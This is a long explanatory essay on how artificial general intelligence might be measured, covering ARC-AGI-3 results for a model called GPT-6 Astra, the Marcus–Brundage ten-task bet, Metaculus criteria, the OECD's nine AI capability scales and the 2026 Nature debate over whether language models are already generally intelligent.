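The public message had sometimes been stronger. In spring 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described the benchmark much as its title suggests. The two positions are compatible if failing the test rules out AGI but passing it only removes one objection to calling a system AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so a system that can't learn games that ordinary people learn in minutes doesn't qualify.

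Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed that the model builds explicit symbolic descriptions of each game, an approach he has long argued for. He thinks the key question is how robust that ability is, and he expects the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

The score also doesn't fully match Chollet's own definition. His formula divides by all of a system's experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game, which leaves out everything Astra learned in training and all its thinking between moves. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this choice "opinionated", and it has practical advantages, since nobody can count the experiences in a human childhood either. But someone who had played thousands of puzzle games would also need few actions in a new one, so a low action count shows efficient learning only if the games were unfamiliar.

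The private games help guard against overfitting because the designers made them harder than the public games and deliberately different from them. But a developer could still have trained a model on large numbers of invented games in the same format, which the March paper names as a form of overfitting. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI did this.

The score also leaves out cost. Astra's best runs averaged about $340 per game over 55 games with the adapter and $475 without it. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished. Under a definition of AGI that includes human-level cost, this difference would count heavily against Astra, at least until prices fall.

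### Setting Astra against the other proposals

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, without naming a test or a definition. The AGI Society, a research association, then compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. It published the comparison on 10 September 2026 and noted that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

Astra had direct results on the newer, computer-based tests. These include its ARC-AGI-3 scores, 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. ARC Prize measured the ARC-AGI-3 scores itself, while the AGI Society took figures such as the FrontierMath score from OpenAI.

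The evidence on two of the oldest proposed tests came from earlier GPT models. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by creating something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. It is reasonable to expect Astra to do at least as well as its predecessors at conversation, but this is an inference, because nobody had tested it on either.

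Other proposals on the list require a robot body. In the Coffee Test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. In the Robot Student Test, it has to enroll at a university and earn a degree. Astra can't take either test by itself, whatever its abilities. A definition limited to cognitive tasks, such as DeepMind's, would exclude the Coffee Test. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs people are paid for, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index sample only part of that work.

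The AGI Society also refused to credit Astra with another system's work. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the solution, and OpenAI used Astra to convert the proof into a form that a computer can check, so Astra's profile should include only the conversion.

### Eight out of ten

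Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, drew up one of the listed tests in December 2024 for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. They didn't name a reference group for the test's ten tasks, so the right-hand column lists the people who could normally do each task.

| Task | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, summarize it without spoilers and explain the characters' motives | Most viewers |
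| Answer similar questions about a new novel | Most readers |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Many players |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up | Journalists |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Lawyers |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Very few programmers |
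| Turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check | Specialist mathematicians |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | A few authors |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | A few screenwriters |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help | A few scientists |

According to the AGI Society, the two authors consider success on at least eight of the ten tasks strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The last three tasks call for work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so a system that could do only the other seven would not meet the threshold. Probably no human has ever been able to do eight of the ten.

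This makes the list useful for its original purpose, a bet about how far AI will go, but less useful as a test of whether a system matches people. Its coverage is also uneven, since six of the tasks require writing long pieces of text or code and none involves working with other people.

Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus estimated on 6 September that Astra might meet one or two of the criteria. Marcus is a party to the bet, and he made this informal estimate three days after the launch. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video game task, though its games are far simpler than commercial ones. Formalizing the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the mathematical task, but that task covers any proof in the literature, so one impressive example doesn't meet the requirement. Judges would also have to decide what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber" and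 how to interpret similar terms.

### Questions that need every part

*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists two questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, among the proposed tests. For each question, forecasters predict when a single system will meet four conditions. Metaculus needed criteria that would settle a question about AGI without an argument over definitions.

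| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | At least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what pronouns refer to | At least 75% on every subject of MMLU and 90% on average |
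| Exams or coding | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | At least 90% on interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS |
| Games or physical work | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complex model car from written instructions |

The system must also be unified, so four specialized programs bundled together don't qualify. For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game.

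Both questions use a floor rule, so a system must pass all four parts. The MMLU part has its own floor, requiring at least 75% in every subject as well as a 90% average. When each question closes therefore depends on the part that is hardest to pass or to check.

The SAT part shows how a question can stay open after an AI system has the ability it tests. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the required score of about 600. But GPT-4 had trained on a large part of the internet, where old SAT exams are easy to find. The limit of ten training exams was a sensible guard against memorization when the question was written, but a modern language model can hardly meet it, and outsiders couldn't confirm it if one did.

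Part of a proposed test can also remain unresolved because nobody runs it. The Loebner Prize contest ended after 2019, so someone would have to organize an equivalent. Companies have little reason to do so, because they train their chatbots to say that they are AI.

The tests themselves also contain errors. In 2024, Gema and colleagues checked a sample of the virology questions in MMLU and found problems in 57% of them, including wrong answers in the official key. If the key is wrong for more than a quarter of the questions in a subject, a system that knows the subject perfectly will score below 75%. An error like this in one of MMLU's 57 subjects would barely affect an average, but under a floor rule it could keep the question open indefinitely.

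Organizers can interpret such conditions generously, and probably should. But the attraction of these questions was that they left little to interpretation.

### How test batteries age

Saturation is the simplest way for a test to lose its value. Once leading models score near 100%, the test can't be used to distinguish them, and ARC-AGI-3 reached that point with the Provider Adapter within about half a year. Contamination is harder to notice because the scores still look informative. If ARC Prize is right that models train on millions of invented tasks similar to those in the test, contamination no longer requires anyone to leak the answers.

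Researchers also abandon tests because machines pass them. In 2025, Jones and Bergen found that judges in a five-minute Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Few people concluded that GPT-4.5 was AGI. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* calls the Turing test defunct.

Rejecting a test after a system passes it can look like moving the goalposts, and sometimes it is. There is good reason to do it when the system can pass without the ability the test was meant to show. For example, ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled some people. But a machine's passing can't be the only reason for rejecting a test, or no machine could ever qualify.

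When ARC Prize replaces a test, it looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so each new version starts near zero by design. The 0.5% in March 2026 reflected the newest gap that researchers could find, and was little evidence of the models' overall level. If a battery drops every test that machines pass and keeps those they fail, AI will look far from human level until nobody can think of another test it fails.

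*How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" with no fixed tasks. The judge can design any experience and doesn't reveal it beforehand, so no developer could train for it. But two systems with different judges would face different tests, which would make their results hard to compare, and much would depend on how inventive the judge was.

Metaculus, by contrast, wrote its conditions down in advance. Nobody can accuse it of changing the conditions after a system meets them, but they now include a defunct contest and an exam rule that no longer fits how developers build models. For a scale that has to place systems over many years, a workable compromise might be to add new tests on a published schedule and keep counting the old ones, so that a system keeps the credit for what it can already do.

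ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI self-improvement, neither of which most people can do easily. If the next version of ARC-AGI tests these, its reference group will no longer be members of the public who walk into a testing center, and a low score will not mean what it did on the first three versions.

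## The OECD's nine scales: placement by expert judgment

In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the AI Capability Indicators, nine scales on which experts judge how close AI has come to human ability. The OECD has no AI test battery of its own, so the experts used existing test results where good ones were available and their own judgment where they weren't. They gave AI a level on each scale but no overall level.

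### Nine domains, five levels

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings, which describe AI in November 2024:

| Domain | Level (of 5) | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o, just over the threshold |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's social robot AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based programs for planning and checking |
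| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | 3 | Specialized vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation |

Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the matching human ability. The OECD describes each step in words. Here are shortened versions of the language scale and the manipulation scale, which is about handling objects:

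| Level | Language | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Captures tone and humor, thinks critically, learns any language from little data and never stops learning | Matches a skilled person anywhere, for example in helping someone dress |
| 4 | Interprets context, draws on web-scale knowledge, handles speech and images as well as text, and covers some languages with little data | Copes with clutter and moving parts, but more slowly than a person; unloads a dishwasher |
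| 3 | Reliably gets meanings right, shows some logic and social reasoning, and improves through further training | Handles more materials amid moderate clutter; sets a table |
| 2 | Writes grammatically and solves basic problems in the best-documented languages | Picks toy blocks off a table and puts them in a container |
| 1 | Matches keywords in one language, using rules that people wrote | Moves boxes of cereal from fixed positions |

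The OECD's scales put a model that can discuss almost any subject just one level away from a robot that can put away toy blocks. This is because the experts wrote the lower levels of each scale to describe what AI could already do, and the upper levels to describe what it still couldn't. The OECD acknowledges that the uniform 2s and 3s are an indirect result of this design, so these ratings aren't evidence that AI's abilities are even.

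The nine ratings also describe AI as a field rather than any single system. Creativity is rated level 3 because AlphaZero found surprising strategies, while language models are typically at level 2 on that scale. The AI Index's contrast between olympiad medals and misread clocks similarly describes the field.

### Who chose the levels

According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales. Another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024, some looking at the whole framework and others at a scale in their own field. Each scale had its own authors, from 14 people for social interaction to one, Elena Messina, for manipulation.

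Eight of the 15 computer scientists who rated AI for the OECD in 2021 and 2022 are also among the authors, reviewers and advisers listed in the OECD's (2025) technical report. One of them, Hernández-Orallo, co-wrote the metacognition scale and based it on how much each task demands, as he did in his work with Zhou.

The evidence varied greatly between domains. The language assessment sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers use, each with its own benchmarks. The vision assessment covered 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. It also covered 32 component skills, rated using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers. For manipulation, Messina found 11 benchmark tasks, but none fully covered levels 4 and 5. The rating for knowledge, learning and memory is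 based on how systems are built, not on test scores.

It is less clear how the experts settled disagreements. Reviewers' comments led to revisions, and the robotics team used workshops and interviews to build a consensus. But the OECD's account of the method gives no votes, individual ratings or measure of agreement, so an outsider can't tell whether a rating of 2 was unanimous or a compromise. For example, the metacognition experts put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3", but the summary table lists only a 2.

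### Half of level 4 and a gap at level 3

The OECD states its placement rule in two ways. In the overview, a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of a level to be placed there. In the chapter on method, AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects of the capability" up to that level, although any specific system may lack some.

The difference matters for a system whose abilities are spread over several levels. The language scale has six dimensions: meaning, modality (speech or text, understanding or producing), number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. Suppose an invented system meets the level 4 description on three of them and level 3 on five, and then improves on one of its stronger dimensions:

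| | Dimensions met at level 2 | At level 3 | At level 4 | Placement under "most" | Placement under "all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Under "most", half of level 4 counts for nothing, but one more strength lifts the system to level 4 while it still fails part of level 3. Under "all", the gap at level 3 holds it at level 2 whatever else improves. (The OECD's experts don't count dimensions this mechanically.)

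GPT-4o resembled the first row. It arguably had the web-scale knowledge that belongs to level 4, but the experts thought its weak analytical reasoning, invented facts and inability to learn dynamically counted against it. They still rated it level 3 because it had most of the other aspects of that level. The stricter wording would have put it at level 2. One of the three complaints seems misplaced, since dynamic learning first appears in the description of level 5.

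Splitting intelligence into nine domains makes the placement problem smaller, but the experts still had to solve it within each domain. In problem solving, language models could take problems in everyday language, which is a level 3 skill, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1. The published rating of 2 comes from planning programs, which are superhuman in narrow areas such as logistics, and not from averaging the language models' two levels. In social interaction, GPT-4o and AIBO are both at level 2, with different strengths. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body and little social perception, whereas AIBO had a body and basic perception but was worse at solving social problems.

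The scales aren't fully consistent with one another either. Solving the problem of made-up answers appears at level 5 for knowledge, while critical evaluation of one's own knowledge appears at level 3 for metacognition. The OECD accepts that it may need to harmonize the scales.

### Fifteen experts and a numeracy test

The best data on agreement between raters come from the same project's earlier studies. For the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), computer scientists judged whether AI could answer each question in the Survey of Adult Skills, which tests reading and everyday mathematics. They chose from five ratings, from 0% (a confident no) to 100% (a confident yes), or answered "don't know". They were to assume that a team had a year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques. Eleven experts rated the questions in both subjects, and four specialists in mathematical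 reasoning, including Dan Hendrycks, later joined them to rate the mathematics questions.

The table below counts 25% as a no and 75% as a yes, and leaves out undecided answers. The fourth row shows how often two-thirds would have agreed if every yes or no had been a coin toss.

| | Reading | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 57 | 56 |
| More than half of the experts agreed | 54 | 53 |
| At least two-thirds agreed | 48 | 18 |
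| Two-thirds agreement expected by chance | About 21 | About 15 |
| Experts' average ratings | 46% to 100% | The whole scale |

The experts agreed far more often than chance would predict on reading, but barely more often on numeracy. The disagreement on numeracy reflected two opposing groups rather than guessing. Five experts thought AI could do at most a fifth of the numeracy test, and four thought it could do at least four-fifths. The headline result, that AI could solve about two-thirds of the test, therefore depended heavily on how many people from each group the OECD had invited.

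The optimists and pessimists had different systems in mind. Some experts imagined a narrow solution for each question, and others a single system that could handle any question of that kind. In one reading question, for example, the reader must use two bar charts ranking ten countries to find two countries within a certain range. Optimists argued that developers could train a system on enough similar charts. Pessimists replied that a general system for charts, images and text would need breakthroughs that developers couldn't achieve with $1 million.

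Clearer instructions didn't fix this. The four specialists were told to imagine one system taking the whole test, but their ratings still diverged, partly because some counted the progress they expected during the year of preparation. Yet in discussion, all four agreed that AI couldn't do the test at the time but would soon be able to.

Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the project collected expert judgments. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was generally low, but discussion usually revealed a broad consensus. This consensus is somewhat reassuring about the indicators, which came out of discussion and review. But discussion can lead experts to agree on a description ("good at facts, poor at reasoning") without agreeing on the number that should go with it.

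A larger panel would be hard to assemble. Baret and colleagues approached 170 experienced researchers for a study using a school science test, and 18 completed the survey. They offered some of the researchers €800, which worked much better than offering co-authorship. The team concluded that repeating such a survey regularly might not be feasible and turned to benchmarks and competitions, with experts to interpret them, and the indicators grew out of that compromise.

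### What judgment adds, and what it costs

Experts can discount a success that isn't dependable. The three vision applications at level 4 could have raised the field's rating, but the panel judged their performance too unreliable. Experts can also judge abilities that no benchmark covers. A roboticist can say with some confidence that robots can't yet help a person dress, even if nobody has built a test for it that an index like Epoch's could include.

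Placement by expert judgment is slow and hard to reproduce. The OECD spent five years developing the indicators, and the ratings were seven months old when it published them. The panel judged an early version of OpenAI's o1 too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score is a reason to revisit the panel's general complaint about analytical reasoning, although the panel's complaint about learning may still stand. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a new model within days, but repeating the expert ratings would require recruiting a second panel, which might interpret "most aspects" differently.

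The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026 and a monthly expert survey to cover abilities that benchmarks miss. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which was online by February 2026, still labels the indicators a beta version. No new ratings appear to have followed, so the published levels are best read as a record of what AI could do in late 2024.

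### What policymakers can do with nine ratings

The scales are meant to help governments compare AI with the demands of particular jobs. In 2026 the OECD published a measure that makes this comparison. It covers all nine domains and includes an AI Capability Gap Index, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The OECD (2026) found that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision. A ministry planning retraining needs to know which occupations are exposed to which systems, and a single level for AI would hide this. The ratings can also show an education ministry which teaching tasks AI might take over.

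Comparing a job's requirements with the best AI rating in each domain can make AI look more capable than any available product. In the OECD's ratings, a language model reached level 3 in language and AlphaZero reached level 3 in creativity, so a job that needs both would seem to be within AI's reach even though no available product combines them. An employer would need a single system's ratings across domains, which the indicators provide only in scattered examples.

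With nine separate ratings, policymakers also have no single level to which they can attach legal duties. A law on "level 3 AI" would have to specify the scale or say how many scales must reach level 3, which would be an aggregation rule. The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for AGI. This floor rule is very demanding. It requires a body, so a language model could not meet it by itself. Most people could not meet it either, because level 5 in creativity means work on a par with the world's best creators.

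## The dispute over whether missing abilities disqualify language models

The OECD's suggested benchmark for AGI would exclude a system that fell short on even one of its nine scales. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, takes almost the opposite view. In it, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue that current language models are generally intelligent despite the abilities they lack.

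Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a similar case in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the chatbots of the time with ENIAC, which people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable by later standards. They wrote that fixing every flaw in a language model would mean building a superintelligence, which is a separate project. About a week later, Marcus (2023) rejected the claim that AGI had already arrived in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*.

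### The case in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", a definition readers quote in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Johnson, who summarized their argument for the University of California, writes that they think general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike way of thinking, or superhuman ability. They consider it unfair to expect a machine to be perfect or to master everything, since no person does.

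They sort the evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | What it requires | Their verdict on current models |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few people achieve them |

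The results supporting the first two tiers come from different systems. GPT-4.5 did well in the Turing test, while Gemini Deep Think is one of the models that reached a gold-medal score. The tiers therefore describe language models as a group, and placing any one model on a tier would require results from that model.

Chen and colleagues set no pass mark because they think any exact threshold is arbitrary. In their view, evidence accumulates as it does when we get to know a person, and no single failure is decisive. Their rule is therefore much more lenient than a floor, though their definition says "almost all" tasks, which seems to leave room for only a few failures.

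Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as a system that exhibits "all the cognitive abilities humans can" (quoted in The News, *New AGI benchmark*, 2026). He suggests training a system only on material from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost no individual could pass that test. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to compare machines with one person, as Chen and colleagues do, or with what human brains have shown to be possible, as Hassabis does.

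In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, ask whether even humans are truly general and call AGI a flawed concept. If they are right, missing abilities can't disqualify language models from a category that people don't belong to either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the view that nobody has general intelligence but set it aside because they consider it too far removed from most discussion of AI.

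### Can behavior settle the question?

Some replies object to the kind of evidence before they discuss any particular deficit. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, but engineers built language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In his view, that mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to infer intelligence.

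Vannacci's argument would also rule out human intelligence if neuroscientists one day explained all human behavior in terms of cells and chemistry, yet we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent. He could answer that people are intelligent by definition, since the concept comes from them, but then his argument would depend on the definition and not on how much we know about the mechanism. Knowing what a model was trained to do also tells us little about how it solves a given problem. *Six misconceptions about large language models* says that describing them as next-token predictors is accurate but misleading as a complete account.

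The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises an older objection in the Daily Nous thread. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. This is a convincing point about the concept of intelligence, but it matters less for a capability scale, which rates what a system can do. If such a table existed, it would give the right answers, so a firm deciding whether to use it could reasonably rate it highly.

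Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a more practical objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They think Chen and colleagues have weakened the original meaning of AGI, which was flexible and reliable competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Benchmarks remove much of the real-world context, and developers can train for them. Some of their evidence is weak. The slow economic gains they cite may reflect slow adoption, and their workplace studies are from 2023, before the models under dispute existed. Their evidence of particular failures is stronger.

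### Three claims in one objection

"Language models can't do this" may mean that today's models can't do it, that no model built this way ever will, or that a system without the ability isn't general at any level. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the other two. For example, early chatbots were bad at arithmetic, but GPT-5 earned full marks for it.

Critics disagree about whether language models could gain the abilities they lack. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 couldn't store new long-term memories, an ability their definition of AGI requires, but they treat the gap as a problem that researchers may solve. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, finds it plausible that if general intelligence requires an agent that forms its own goals, language models don't have it now and never could.

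Google DeepMind's 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" rates ChatGPT as a general system, at the lowest level of its scale, even though it acknowledges that ChatGPT is unreliable at maths and facts. On a scale with several levels, a weakness can lower a system's level without removing it from the scale.

### Learning and memory after training

A language model can learn a new game from rules and examples in its prompt, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count this as one of five ways in which such models are general. But while a person who learns a card game on Monday will usually play it better on Friday, a model normally loses the skill when the session ends, because playing doesn't change its weights, the numbers set during training.

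Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), is among those who consider the inability to learn continually from experience a basic flaw in language models, because he thinks intelligence depends on it. Models still seem to have this flaw in 2026. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly on ARC-AGI-3, but that learning took place within a session. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, which Scientific American published two weeks after Astra's release, still lists limits on learning among the shortcomings of current models.

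Long-term memory is a related but easier problem, because a system can remember a fact without becoming better at anything. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory came from a test with external tools switched off. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, from September 2026, notes that the assistants researchers use increasingly have memory that lasts between sessions. Such products can remember some things even if the model inside them is unchanged.

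Whether a missing ability disqualifies a language model depends on what counts as part of the system. A tester has to decide whether to rate the weights or the whole product. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a philosophy blog thread, says that nothing in nature separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one conversation from another, and that companies have drawn these lines for us. That goes too far, since the two models have different weights and different scores.

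Neither gap has to be permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting a model's weights as it gains experience. Whether this would work well is an open question, but it would extend current methods. A critic who says that language models can never learn continually therefore needs to explain why this approach must fail.

### Made-up facts

Chen and colleagues respond to complaints that language models invent facts by pointing out that people also have false memories and biases, and often state them confidently. They add that newer models invent facts less often.

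Elisa Freschi, a philosopher who commented on Daily Nous, objects that a language model's errors differ in kind from a person's. A model errs by picking the wrong statistical association, so it can make mistakes that no person would. Another commenter notes that philosophy professors can usually say roughly where their knowledge ends, and expects these warnings to match the professors' actual errors much better than a language model's warnings would match its own.

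An assistant that marks its doubtful answers can be far more useful than an equally accurate one that doesn't. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and get 10 wrong. The first marks 20 answers as doubtful, and all its errors are among them, so a user has to check only 20. The second sounds equally sure of everything, so a user has to check all 100.

There is some evidence that language models resemble the second assistant. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The models' final ratings often agreed with people's. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment or lower their confidence, while the models gave confident verdicts even when they were told that the evidence was uncertain.

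That experiment and GPT-5's high rate of false answers about obscure facts both date from 2025, before the newest models, so they don't show how often current models make things up. The problem has not disappeared, though. The life science guide still tells researchers to verify what an assistant writes, even when it can search the web. Chen and colleagues' reply that people also invent facts answers the claim that a system that does so can't be general. But it doesn't show that models are as dependable as people, which a level based on human performance would require.

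### Failures on easy tasks

Hassabis complains that today's systems are inconsistent and sometimes get simple maths problems wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that models are sensitive to a prompt's wording. They cite a 2025 medical study in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. A model that gives the right answer without the information it should need is probably relying on something else, such as clues in the wording.

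Newer models still have this weakness. On Humanity's First Exam, even the five best models did much worse when they had to get every version of an easy question right every time. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports on another new test in which some newer models did worse than older ones.

It is risky to call such a failure permanent, as a discussion of pictures in the Leiter Reports thread shows. One commenter cited an example from the statistician Gary Smith, who asks chatbots to draw a possum and label its body parts. They draw the animal well but place the labels almost at random, so "ear" may point to a foot. The commenter blamed this on learning from text instead of experience.

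A computer vision engineer replied in early 2026 that the failure was probably an engineering problem. Developers had often trained the vision part separately and attached it to the language model afterward, so the model missed details, such as some of the cats in a photograph. He expected models to pass tests like Smith's within one to three years. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra beat specialist software at detecting objects. That is a different task from labeling a possum, but the weakness he described shrank sooner than he expected.

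A few strange failures don't make a system narrow, since intelligent people also misread clocks and miscount. But a 2% failure rate on easy steps is serious for someone who wants a system to work without supervision, because over 50 independent steps the system would make at least one mistake about 64% of the time.

### Learning from few examples

The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to train on the whole internet. He said it would be more compact than us and would have read far less, but would learn and reason better. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, also includes learning efficiency in its definition of AGI.

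Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed only a year. The analogy shows that slow learning doesn't reduce a skill once someone has it, but not that learning speed is irrelevant to general intelligence, which is partly about handling new tasks. If both masters took up Go tomorrow, most of us would expect the fast learner to improve sooner.

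It is easy to confuse how efficiently a language model learns during training with how efficiently it learns afterward. Language models still need far more text than a child hears, and nobody in the debate denies it. Once trained, however, they can learn some new things from very little, and Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. A supporter could say that comparing training with childhood alone is unfair, because training stands in for evolution as well. For placing a finished system, efficiency after training matters more, because the training is already done.

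A stronger version of the objection is that models can only interpolate, filling in cases between the examples they have seen, and will fail at anything truly new. A commenter in the Leiter Reports thread cites work by LeCun and others on why this is hard to test. Data such as text or images can vary in so many ways at once that almost any new input lies outside the range of the examples, so nearly everything a model does with new inputs counts as extrapolation.

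Mathematics is a more concrete test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismiss the models' solutions to some Erdős problems (open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős) as mostly fast recombination of known techniques. That was reasonable for the early cases. According to a paper on some of those solutions, quoted by another commenter in the thread, the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems.

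The evidence has since become stronger. Nautilus reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem. The model supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians checked it. Human mathematicians also recombine known techniques, so it is hard to say what a model would have to do to meet this objection. Hassabis's relativity test at least sets a clear standard, though passing it would require far more than general intelligence.

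### The physical world and the body

Several commenters on Leiter Reports hold that language models have no idea of how things are outside text. LeCun has long made the related argument that intelligence needs a model of the physical world and that training on text will not provide one.

Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, models have known something about the physical world for years. The test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues asks what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full marks for common sense. GPT-5 did less well on visual tests, earning only half the points for a set of tasks that includes judging whether the events in a short video are physically possible.

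Newer language models can sometimes build a working model of a small world. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Astra wrote a program to predict how the patrols in a maze would move. A maze on a grid is much simpler than a kitchen, so this doesn't show that Astra understands everyday physics. But it is evidence against the claim that a language model can only repeat descriptions of a world and can't predict what will happen in it.

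Other critics think that intelligence needs a body. In *Narrow and general intelligence*, Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026) report that many of these critics trace the breadth of human intelligence to the need to keep a body in a stable condition. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), by a robotics group at Brown University, argues that language models lack something profound, however fluent they are.

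Chen and colleagues argue that requiring a body for general intelligence is biased against AI. People would consider an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, they say, and Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that their definition is based on the tasks humans can do, some of which involve moving and handling things. They can't call it biased to require a physical ability if they define general intelligence by human abilities.

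A definition could keep missing physical abilities from disqualifying language models by covering only mental tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they leave out movement and touch. Language models still lack bodies of their own, but whether that counts against them depends on which tasks the scale covers. It matters on a scale for all human work but not on one limited to office work.

A lack of experience can also affect purely mental tasks. Brian Leiter, a law professor and blogger, writes that models decide court cases more like law students than like judges, because models learn from written opinions while judges also act on reasons they don't write down. If he is right, a robot body wouldn't help much, since the models would need access to what experienced people know but don't record.

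### Goals of one's own

Quattrociocchi and colleagues count "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original requirements for AGI and say current models lack persistent goals and depend on people to set up and check their work. Sutton also considers goals essential to intelligence.

Chen and colleagues accept that today's models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually start only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. They think an oracle that was always right would be intelligent even if it never wanted anything. According to Johnson, they see growing autonomy as a reason for careful design and oversight, not as a sign of greater intelligence.

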